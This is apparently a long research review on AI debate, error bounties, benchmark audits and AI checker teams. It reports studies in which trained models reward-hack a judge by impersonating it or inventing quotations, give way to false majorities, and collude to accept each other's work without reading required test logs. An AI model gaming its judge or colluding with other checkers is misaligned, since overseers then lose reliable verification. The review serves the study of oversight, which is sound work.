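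These results are encouraging but weaker than they look. Judging by the percentages, only 92 people took part in the main debate experiment and 80 in the adviser experiment. With so few people, neither the 9-point gap in final accuracy nor the difference between 57.6% and chance is statistically significant. The debate group also started 10 points lower, which left more room for improvement. People in the two discussion experiments read a debate before they talked, and by then their accuracy had already risen by 11 points in one experiment and 4 in the other. Based on the reported percentages, the average gain across all three groups was about 10 points.

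Over 40 further experiments used AI models as judges. The table compares the main human result with results for models that were not told to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
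| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People gained the most, but every model except Gemma ended up far more accurate than the people did. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they could learn little from a debate and it might mislead them.

To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. This lowered the larger models' starting accuracy to 50–54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, while the other three changed little. Two of the five larger models therefore did correct some of their judgments, despite the paper's title. The researchers also told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds for good reasons, so a model that kept its false belief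 may have been playing its role.

Panels of judges were more accurate when their members did not have to agree. After the debates, majority votes among people were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. Discussion did not significantly improve these results. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach consensus cut their accuracy from 49% to 44%, because judges gave in to the majority even when it was wrong. But discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied models from 58% to 64%.

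### How wording sways people

A judge can also respond to how well a debater speaks. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) built 68 debates from four detective stories. In each debate, one AI model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges were 369 people who had not read the story. Each saw one debate and earned a bonus if they identified the culprit.

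Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered versions in which one side used a rhetorical trick. The tricks were technical jargon, logical fallacies, longer arguments, and anchoring, which means returning to information that the judge saw early on. Liu and colleagues rewrote the arguments and rebuttals of the side using the trick and left the opponent's speeches unchanged. The side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect used the tricks equally often.

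On average, the tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise split evenly, a trick would give the side using it about 59% of the votes. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one of them.

The experiment kept the story's facts the same, but the tricks changed more than the wording of the arguments. The longer arguments contained an extra supporting reason, and a fallacy also changes an argument's logic. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the trick and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore measure how well people resist tricks that had already worked on a model, and tricks that hadn't been screened this way might have less effect.

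Speaking order was associated with an even larger difference, but differences between the stories may explain it. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second. Each story used only one order, so this compares two stories with two others, and the culprits in the first two may have been easier to identify.

The 88 judges who correctly said afterwards which side had used a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. Neither comparison shows that warnings or checklists would help, because more careful readers may have been better both at identifying tricks or relevant evidence and at reaching the right verdict.

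### Training with debate

A debater trained on a judge's verdicts can learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge scored each solution alone. In debate training, the same model also learned to act as a critic. Its reward for writing a solution was the share of eight judge votes that accepted the solution, and its reward as critic was the remaining share.

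Without a critic, the author soon learned to exploit the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained passages that impersonated the judge or a critic. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%), and training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Avoiding the decline matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

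The critic also tried to exploit the judge. In early tests it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions had little lasting effect, because it got more reward by attacking every solution. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the author reply made the weakened judge more reliable, although the author also started using capital letters and accusations.

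It is unclear how much the critic needs training. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn alongside the author gave no improvement. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found in 2026 that an untrained critic was usually enough. The group generated many answers and critiques and selected those that did best with the judge, instead of training models. Adding a critic generally improved the accuracy of the selected answers, but selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference. However, the experiment used only 28 questions, and selecting among existing answers can't teach a model a new way to fool the judge.

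### Why the results differ

The three studies of judges answer different questions, as the table shows.

| | Elasky and colleagues | Carro and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge can check | The program or puzzle | Claims, against the judge's own knowledge | Each side's account of the story |
| How debaters choose sides | The critic may agree | The researchers assign them | The researchers assign them |
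| Main comparison | One adviser, or the answer alone | The judge's earlier answer, or one adviser | The same debate without tricks |

The studies disagree most clearly about whether debate helps model judges. Debate improved three of the five judges in Elasky and colleagues' study by 8 to 11 points, while most of the judges in Carro and colleagues' study gained little or lost accuracy. Differences between the tasks could explain this. A judge can test a critic's objection to a program by working through an example, which it can't do for a claim about 1970s aviation policy. The critics in the programming study also gave their honest opinion, whereas one debater in every factual debate had to defend a falsehood.

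The models also differed in how well they could do their tasks alone. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve only 29% of the puzzles, compared with 61% for its debater, so it had much to gain from a critic. Most of the larger models in Carro and colleagues' study already knew at least 84% of the answers. Both studies found that judges gain little when they can already do the task, and that one-sided advice is unreliable. For example, an adviser lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84% to 77%.

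The two studies of people are compatible, because debate could help people on average and still reward a debater for using jargon. Carro and colleagues measured whether a debate improves on what people believed before, and Liu and colleagues measured whether style can change the verdict within a debate. Liu and colleagues did not ask for a verdict before the debate or compare debate with a single adviser, so their result doesn't show that people would judge better without debate.

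### Finding the error and convincing the judge

A debate can correct an error only if somebody finds it and the judge recognises it. Elasky and colleagues' results show these steps separately. The table, which covers only wrong answers, shows how often the critic objected and how often the judge rejected the answer after a full debate.

| Judge | Critic objected | Judge rejected the answer |
|---|---|---|
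| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 73% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 47% | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63% | 57% |

Critics let about a fifth to a half of the wrong answers pass, so those errors never came up in the debate. These figures count any objection to a wrong answer as a catch, even if the critic gave a bad reason.

In one programming debate, the program had to build a tree with a given total size, but it accepted totals that no tree could have. The judge approved the program when working alone. After the critic pointed out the true minimum total, the judge constructed a new test case and found the fault.

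In another debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence, citing a special rule for zero that did not exist. In a third case, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it because of a bug that the code explicitly prevented.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar gap in training. A model that learned from the correct answers became good at classifying solutions as right or wrong. When they instead rewarded the model for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.

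A critic may also lose the judge's trust before it reaches the real error. Arcadia Alignment turned off its critics' private reasoning to save money. As a result, the critics often listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge was suspicious.

A debate can end in a correct verdict without exposing a flaw in the argument. In a mathematics debate that Elasky and colleagues describe, the proposer's final answer was right, but its argument depended on an unproved claim about which sequence gives the maximum. The critic accepted the claim without checking it. This debate would count as a success in a trial scored only on final answers.

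## Error bounties and public competitions in practice

Organisers have offered money for finding errors in chatbot answers, exam questions, scientific papers and software. These schemes run into problems that experiments usually leave out. For example, authors may refuse to cooperate, or an organiser may have to rule on complaints about its own product.

### A bounty on a chatbot's answers

MiroMind, a company that sells an AI research assistant, offers subscribers $100 for each error they find in the assistant's answers. According to MiroMind's *What counts as a wrong answer*, the company accepts reports of false statements of fact, references that don't exist or don't support the claim, and faulty steps in an argument or calculation. Its reviewers check each report against authoritative sources such as court databases and peer-reviewed papers.

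MiroMind's bounty rules exclude, among other things, computer code, predictions, uploaded files, conversations with more than one prompt and answers from the cheaper standard mode. Only the first person to report an error gets paid, and nobody can earn more than $500 a month or $3,000 in total. *Verifiable AI* advertises $10 million in one place and $1 million in another. The smaller figure matches its limit of 10,000 errors at $100 each. Because of the $3,000 cap, the company would have to pay at least 334 people to reach $1 million.

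Under the condition for a worthwhile bounty, a subscriber whose time is worth $50 an hour should spend an hour searching only if the chance of finding a payable error is above one in two. But somebody who notices an error during ordinary work can report it with almost no effort. Subscribers can also improve their chances by asking about subjects that the assistant handles badly. This helps the company find weaknesses, but the number of errors found doesn't measure how often ordinary answers are wrong.

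MiroMind runs the bounty, judges the reports and makes the assistant being tested. It says its reviewers tend to favour the submitter in borderline cases, but the company pays $100 for each report they accept, and there is no formal appeal. The reviewers try at least ten times to reproduce an error and don't pay if they can't, unless the submitter supplies convincing further evidence. If the assistant makes a mistake in one answer out of 20, ten attempts will miss it about 60% of the time.

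Submitters lose little by filing a false report, since the form takes about two minutes and requires no deposit. To check a report, MiroMind may have to run ten tests and search the literature. The caps limit its payouts but not the number of false reports it has to read.

### How Humanity's Last Exam rewarded difficulty

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI paid for questions that AI models could not answer. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the resulting test, HLE. The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

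Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models, making more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed on about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. The reviewers had graduate degrees in relevant fields, but they did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is seldom enough for a question at the limits of expert knowledge, so in many cases only the contributor had worked through the answer.

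Jin and colleagues, who built the KINA test, blame errors in tests like HLE on reviewers who free-ride. But the entry rule would have let in many errors even if every contributor had been honest and careful. A model fails a question when its answer differs from the answer key, so if the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly fails and the question looks difficult.

Suppose that contributors write 10,000 questions, 3% of them have wrong keys, and no model ever makes the same mistake as the key. All 300 faulty questions then pass the filter. The better the models are, the fewer sound questions pass with them:

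| Sound questions that the models answer correctly | Sound questions that pass | Faulty questions that pass | Share of passing questions with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,850 | 300 | 6% |
| 80% | 1,940 | 300 | 13% |
| 95% | 485 | 300 | 38% |
| 99% | 97 | 300 | 76% |

In HLE, about 19% of attempts produced a question that the models failed. If 3% of attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those passed the filter, they would make up about 16% of the questions that reached the reviewers. When several models agree on a different answer, a contributor would normally have reason to check the key, but under this filter the disagreement brings the contributor closer to a prize.

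### Audits and repairs

After releasing HLE, the organisers invited the public to report errors through a bounty programme, which ended on 21 March 2025. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, the organisers removed all correctly reported errors, along with questions that a web search could easily answer. They replaced some of the removed questions from a backup pool and finalised the test at 2,500 questions in April.

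Many errors remained. Later that year FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI to compare HLE's biology and chemistry answers with published research. The Decoder reported the result in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues also published estimates of how often experts disagree with HLE's answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions, and Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to check and repair the whole test in *HLE-Verified*.

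| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Public set | Experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed with about 18% |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | Physics, several steps of reasoning | 16% of answers incorrect or physically impossible |
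| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 27% sound as released, 46% revised, 28% unresolved |

The audits used different standards, which explains some of the spread. An answer can be defensible and still conflict with some published paper. A question can also have more than one good answer. One physics problem about metal fatigue requires a maximum number of stress cycles, for which engineers commonly use either one million or ten million. HLE's key assumes ten million, so a model that uses one million gets no credit.

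Zhai and colleagues accepted a question unchanged only if reviewers found no problem with its wording or answer. For questions they thought they could fix, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs and a third group chose the final version. Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the repaired test than on the original. On questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, the models scored 30 to 40 points higher. If all the improvement came from those questions, those questions made up between 18% and 33% of the test. This is close to the other audits' figures, so many of the remaining revisions probably fixed faults that did not affect the scores.

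The higher scores don't prove that all the repairs were right. Zhai and colleagues used AI models to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs, although experts made the decisions. If the experts gave too much weight to answers the models agreed on, scores would rise even where the original answer key was correct.

FutureHouse released a smaller set of biology and chemistry questions that it had vetted. HLE's organisers announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting, and later issued HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. It would have been cheaper to pay an independent expert to solve each question, without seeing the answer key, before awarding it a prize. At $200 a question, checking the 550 prizewinning questions would have cost $110,000, or 22% of the prize pool.

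### Questions that anyone can check

Google DeepMind is running a contest for everyday questions that leading models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Contestants have until 15 December 2026 to submit questions, and the prizes are $50,000 worth of merchandise from Kaggle, the competition platform. Google plans to use the best submissions in future versions of Humanity's First Exam, a test of 544 simple questions. One question on the current test shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word.

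*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that are easy to explain, easy for people to solve and surprising for a model to fail. A judge can therefore check the answer key quickly, which was rarely possible with HLE. Quick checking is especially important now that the five best models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. If models correctly answered 97% of the questions with correct keys, and only 1% of submitted questions had wrong keys, a quarter of the questions that models appeared to fail would have wrong keys.

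When these five models had to answer every version of a question correctly in repeated attempts, their average success rate fell to about 86%. Occasional failures like these make it hard to decide what deserves a prize. If a model answers a question correctly 97% of the time, a contestant who asks it 100 times has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. An organiser who paid for any single failure would mostly reward persistence, whereas MiroMind's rule that errors must be reproduced may leave rare but real errors unrewarded. Paying according to how often the model gets a question wrong would avoid both problems, but it would require more testing.

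### The Inverse Scaling Prize and red-teaming contests

In 2022, a group of AI safety researchers offered $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. They called the contest the Inverse Scaling Prize because models normally improve as they grow. They hoped to find flaws that would get worse as models grew further, and excluded most tasks that simply told a model to write something harmful. The rules provided for a grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000.

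The judges awarded no grand or second prizes. Eleven tasks won third prizes, so the organisers paid out $55,000 of the $250,000. In one winning task, the model had to complete a famous saying with a different last word, and larger models were more likely to recite the original. In another, it had to repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistakes, and larger models were more likely to correct them.

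Many of these flaws did not last. Google researchers soon tested the eleven tasks on a model trained with five times as much computing power as any in the contest. Performance still fell as models got larger on four tasks, but on six it fell at first and then recovered. OpenAI's GPT-4 later got every question right on one of the winning tasks. The contest had found real weaknesses in the models of 2022, but a downward trend across those models did not reliably predict how larger ones would perform.

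An entry with a wrong answer key could also have won this prize. If larger models are more likely to know the right answer, they are less likely to match a wrong key, so measured performance falls as model size increases. Judges of such a contest therefore have to check the answer key as well as the trend.

Red-teaming contests have drawn many more entries. In 2025, a public contest on AI agents recorded about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. Anthropic's contest the same year had 339 participants, and four of them shared $55,000. The first contest's success rate of about 3% does not measure how often the agents fail in ordinary use or how many different weaknesses entrants found, because entrants were trying to cause failures and could repeat whatever worked.

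### Paying for mistakes in published papers

The ERROR project began offering bounties for errors in scientific papers in February 2024. Its founders planned to check 100 highly cited papers, mostly in psychology, over four years, with 250,000 Swiss francs from a fund at the University of Bern. Malte Elson, a psychologist and one of the founders, argues that scientists find errors too haphazardly. His example is an influential 2010 economics paper in which a key calculation omitted five of 20 countries. A student discovered the omission three years later while trying to reproduce the results for a class.

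Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, published in August 2024, sets out the payments. A reviewer earns up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus that depends on how serious the errors are, up to 2,500 francs. The paper's author gets 250 francs for supplying data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

The fee makes it worthwhile to review a paper that may have no errors, which a bounty alone often fails to do, and the bonus gives the reviewer a reason to look carefully. This is expensive because a paper with no errors still costs the project up to 1,500 francs, and the budget, which must also cover the bonuses, averages only 2,500 francs per paper.

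By August 2024 the team had selected 134 papers, but only 17 had authors who agreed to take part. Reviewers need the data and code behind each paper, so a review cannot easily go ahead without the authors. Some authors had lost their data or could not legally share it, and many did not reply. An author who suspects a serious mistake has little reason to risk exposing it for 250 francs, so the papers in the project are probably sounder than the ones left out. A high bonus for reviewers does not make authors more willing to take part, and might put them off.

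Reviewers were also hard to find, because they need extensive technical knowledge and no conflict of interest with the authors. Those who qualify are often doctoral students or other early-career researchers, who could harm their prospects by criticising senior colleagues. The project's founders have tried to enlarge the pool, and one of them began teaching a course on error detection in 2023.

The first published review found only minor errors in a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel. Wessel then used a simulation to estimate a 96% chance that the data still contained at least one undiscovered error. Even a review by a well-qualified expert with access to the data is therefore limited evidence that a paper is free of errors.

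### Contests between AI systems

DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered AI systems that searched widely used software for security flaws and wrote repairs without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in the software, plus 18 that were already there. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

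A system that reported a flaw had to supply an input that triggered it, so a computer could do much of the judging. Wrong submissions lowered a team's score through a multiplier. If *r* is the share of a team's submissions that were correct, the multiplier was

1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team that was right half the time kept 94% of its points, one that was right a quarter of the time kept 68%, and one that was right a tenth of the time kept 34%. The penalty was therefore small for teams that guessed a good deal but large for teams that flooded the judge with false reports. That makes sense when a machine can easily reject false reports. If people had to read every report, a team with as many false reports as true ones would waste much of their time and lose only 6% of its points.

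AI has also changed capture-the-flag contests, which are hacking competitions designed for people. Contestants solve security puzzles to find hidden pieces of text. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, report that the top team at one event used AI to solve 27 of 30 puzzles. At another event, one team reportedly spent about $8,000 on AI. Macaulay and colleagues argue that organisers must first decide what a competition is for. Organisers who only want to find flaws can welcome the help, but if they use the ranking to recruit skilled checkers, it may reflect entrants' software and budgets more than their skill.

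AITRAP is a public arena, launched in October 2026, where AI agents add steps of reasoning to shared problems. They earn credits for this, especially when other agents build on their work, and can stake credits to challenge each other's claims. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) studies the arena's 22 agents over nine days. The first author created and runs the platform, so the study is not an independent audit, though most of the data are public.

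On 19 October, four agents held 97.2% of the total score. The organiser then made taxes on earnings less steep, changed the rewards and altered how some agents chose their actions. By 25 October, the top four held 49.4%, though the top ten still held more than 92%. Lei and Lei do not attribute the fall to any one change, because the changes came within two days of each other.

The published rules also differed from the program that paid the rewards. The organiser announced a tenfold reward for extending a long chain of reasoning, but an agent that qualified typically earned 285 credits, or 2.85 times the basic reward of 100. The platform recorded the last five of those credits but did not pay them. The program adds a fixed bonus of 180 credits, which would produce a tenfold total if the basic reward were 20. Lei and Lei do not identify the cause, but an out-of-date basic reward would explain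 the difference.

The bonus had a further condition, meant to stop agents from collecting it by extending their own work. If an agent extended its own step first, nobody could ever earn the bonus for that step, even by making a genuine contribution later. Reviewers on the platform's message board took three days and five attempts to work out these conditions, and a few cases still don't fit. Agents that learned from their actual earnings would have adapted to the program's rules, rather than trusting the announcement and planning for rewards they could not get.

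The arena produced very little evidence about error-finding. It accumulated about 96,000 steps of reasoning but only about 54 recorded outcomes of claims and challenges. About 50 of these were batch withdrawals, which the platform may have carried out automatically, and an agent individually conceded in only three. The agents may have made few errors worth challenging, or building on other agents' work may have been rewarded more than checking it, but the records don't show which.

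### Why counts of errors are not enough

A long list of accepted reports may mean that a bounty works well or that the product is full of errors. DARPA could calculate what share of its planted flaws the teams found, but not what share of the real ones. Later audits of HLE show that its bounty missed many errors, but not whether people would have found more for a larger payment.

To measure the effect of a reward, an organiser has to compare people or systems that receive it with similar ones that don't. None of the schemes below included such a comparison.

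| Scheme | What its record leaves open | A comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| MiroMind's bounty | Whether subscribers would report the same errors without payment | Offer the bounty to a random half of subscribers and an unpaid form to the rest |
| HLE's question prizes | Whether cash attracted better questions than co-authorship alone | Offer cash in some randomly chosen subjects only |
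| ERROR | Whether the bonus makes reviewers more thorough | Pay a random half of reviewers a flat fee with the same average cost |
| AITRAP | Which rule change spread the rewards more widely | Change one rule at a time, on a random half of the problems |

Some of these trials would need more cases than the organisers have. Suppose ERROR reviewed all 100 of its planned papers, half with a bonus and half with a flat fee, and the bonus raised the share of papers in which reviewers found a serious error from 20% to 40%. The difference would be statistically significant by the usual standard only about six times in ten, and a smaller improvement would probably go undetected.

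## Free-riding and collusion among AI checkers: the evidence

When two AI checkers approve a flawed proof, they may have skipped the work, overlooked the same gap, or coordinated to approve everything. The organiser sees two approvals in every case, but the remedies differ. For example, a larger bounty may get a checker to read the proof, but it won't help one that already reads carefully and cannot see the error.

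An organiser can tell these cases apart by planting an error that a diligent checker should catch and changing the conditions:

| | Skipped work | Shared blind spot | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker works alone | Usually catches the error | Misses it | Catches it |
| The checker believes strangers are also checking | Misses it more often | Misses it | Catches it |
| The checker works with a familiar partner | Misses it more often | Misses it | Misses it |
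| The organiser then wipes both checkers' memories | No change | No change | Catches it |
| Logs of the work | No real test | A real test and a wrong conclusion | Signs of an agreement or shared habit |

A checker that skips work even when alone looks like one with a blind spot, and only the logs can separate them.

### Teams that leave the checking undone

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The other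 task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many readers and contain little misinformation, and again it was impossible to meet both goals.

The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points higher a single agent scored than an ordinary team. It also shows this difference for a team with a designated safety lead and a written safety specification.

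| Claude model | Sepsis: single agent | Sepsis: team with lead and document | News: single agent | News: team with lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 84.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 29.0 | 16.6 | 15.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 36.1 | 12.0 | 4.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 | 13.8 | 11.7 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 10.4 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap between a single agent and a team on one task and the smallest on the other. So an organiser can't predict how a team will behave from how capable its model is, or from how the team behaved on another task.

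To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to do these things, even though any of their nine agents could have done them. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average sepsis gap, which shrank from 24 points to 4 when the researchers adjusted for them. They accounted for only 16% of the news gap, and that could be due to chance. Neither figure proves cause and effect, because the researchers only observed whether agents ran tests and did not assign any to do so.

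The agents may not have been free-riding in the economic sense, because nothing in the experiment rewarded them for saving effort. Each coder had a narrow assignment and mostly kept to it, which is often what a user wants.

Giving one coder responsibility for safety helped more than general encouragement. A safety lead with authority to change anyone's code raised the sepsis score by an average of 26 points, and adding the document brought the gain to 32. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did reviewing each coder's work, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. This fits the shared-bounty model, in which the organiser should assign each item to one checker. On the news task, however, a safety lead alone raised the score by only 1.5 points on average.

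The document did not lead sepsis teams to test more often. It seems to have made individual agents more cautious, so some of the gain came from treating more patients, at greater cost, rather than from better checking. The study covers only Claude models, and its agents were building software, not competing to find errors in software written by others.

### Giving way to the majority

A checker can also do the work and then discard the result. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave models problems, each with a wrong answer that other AI models had supposedly endorsed. With two such endorsements, GPT-5.4's accuracy on software problems fell from 100% to 23%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also became less accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the pressure completely.

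The researchers compared the models' private reasoning with their final answers. In one condition, 68% of the reasoning was valid but only 23% of the answers were correct, so in at least 45% of cases the model had worked out the problem but did not give the right answer. Someone who saw only the final answers would think the model had skipped the work.

Models can also follow a crowd when nobody is trying to mislead them. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had large groups of AI agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When agents could see how often others had recommended each song, early choices attracted more and more recommendations, and the groups were generally much more prone to this than people. Choosing songs is unlike checking a proof, but the result is a reason to collect every checker's verdict before showing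 any checker the others' verdicts.

### Different models, same mistakes

Keeping verdicts secret doesn't help if the checkers make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

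Shared errors also bias AI judges, which accept wrong answers they would have given themselves and so overrate similar models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found this bias in all nine judges they tested, even after adjusting for the accuracy of the models being judged. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. In an error-finding contest, such a judge would tend to reject correct reports of errors that it would have made itself.

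Several studies convert correlation into an effective number of independent judges. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

However many judges the organiser adds, the result never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9, from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
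| Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10, from five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| The same study | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 combinations of model and instructions | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Agreement among such judges is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed about how two sentences were related, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed.

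Some of these "shared errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. Suppose two judges each choose the wrong one of two answers 5% of the time, independently, and 3% of the official answers are wrong. Both judges will usually disagree with a wrong official answer, so their measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among their ten small models. But those models make many mistakes of their own, and the result might differ for frontier models that are right 92% of the time.

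### What a second checker is worth

Suppose that two checkers each catch a share *q* of errors and that their misses have a correlation of ρ. The second checker then catches this share of the errors that the first one missed:

q × (1 − ρ)

The table applies this to 1,000 flawed proofs and checkers that each catch 80% of errors, so the first checker misses 200. The last column is for a case where one proof in a hundred is flawed, a check costs 8, and the second checker earns a bounty only for errors the first one missed.

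| Correlation | Errors the second checker adds | Errors both miss | Bounty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 40 | 5,000 |
| 0.21 | 126 | 74 | 6,300 |
| 0.39 | 98 | 102 | 8,200 |
| 0.56 | 70 | 130 | 11,400 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | No bounty is enough |

If the errors two checkers miss have a correlation of 0.56, the second checker finds fewer than half as many new errors as an independent one would. These figures are only illustrative, because the studies measured correlations between judges' wrong verdicts, not between checkers' missed errors.

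How much correlation matters also depends on how the organiser combines the reports. On the Colombian law test, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, but an error-finding contest can use it if the judge can confirm a reported error without relying on the majority.

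### Checkers that relax the rules together

Similar checkers may miss the same errors without ever interacting. In Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of AI agents that did interact developed a shared habit of breaking a rule. Each agent tested a piece of code, and its partner decided whether to accept the work. The rules allowed acceptance only after reading the complete test log, but the agents could exchange only short messages, which never had room for the log. An agent earned 10 points for a correct verdict on its partner's work. That work was usually sound, so accepting it without the log usually earned the points. Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents accepted. Shi and colleagues, who designed the task, had earlier found at least one such round in 94% of runs across ten models.

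Cahyono let the habit form in 15 pairs for each of three models, saved their histories, and then restarted the pairs under different conditions. The table shows the share of later rounds that were collusive.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
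| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

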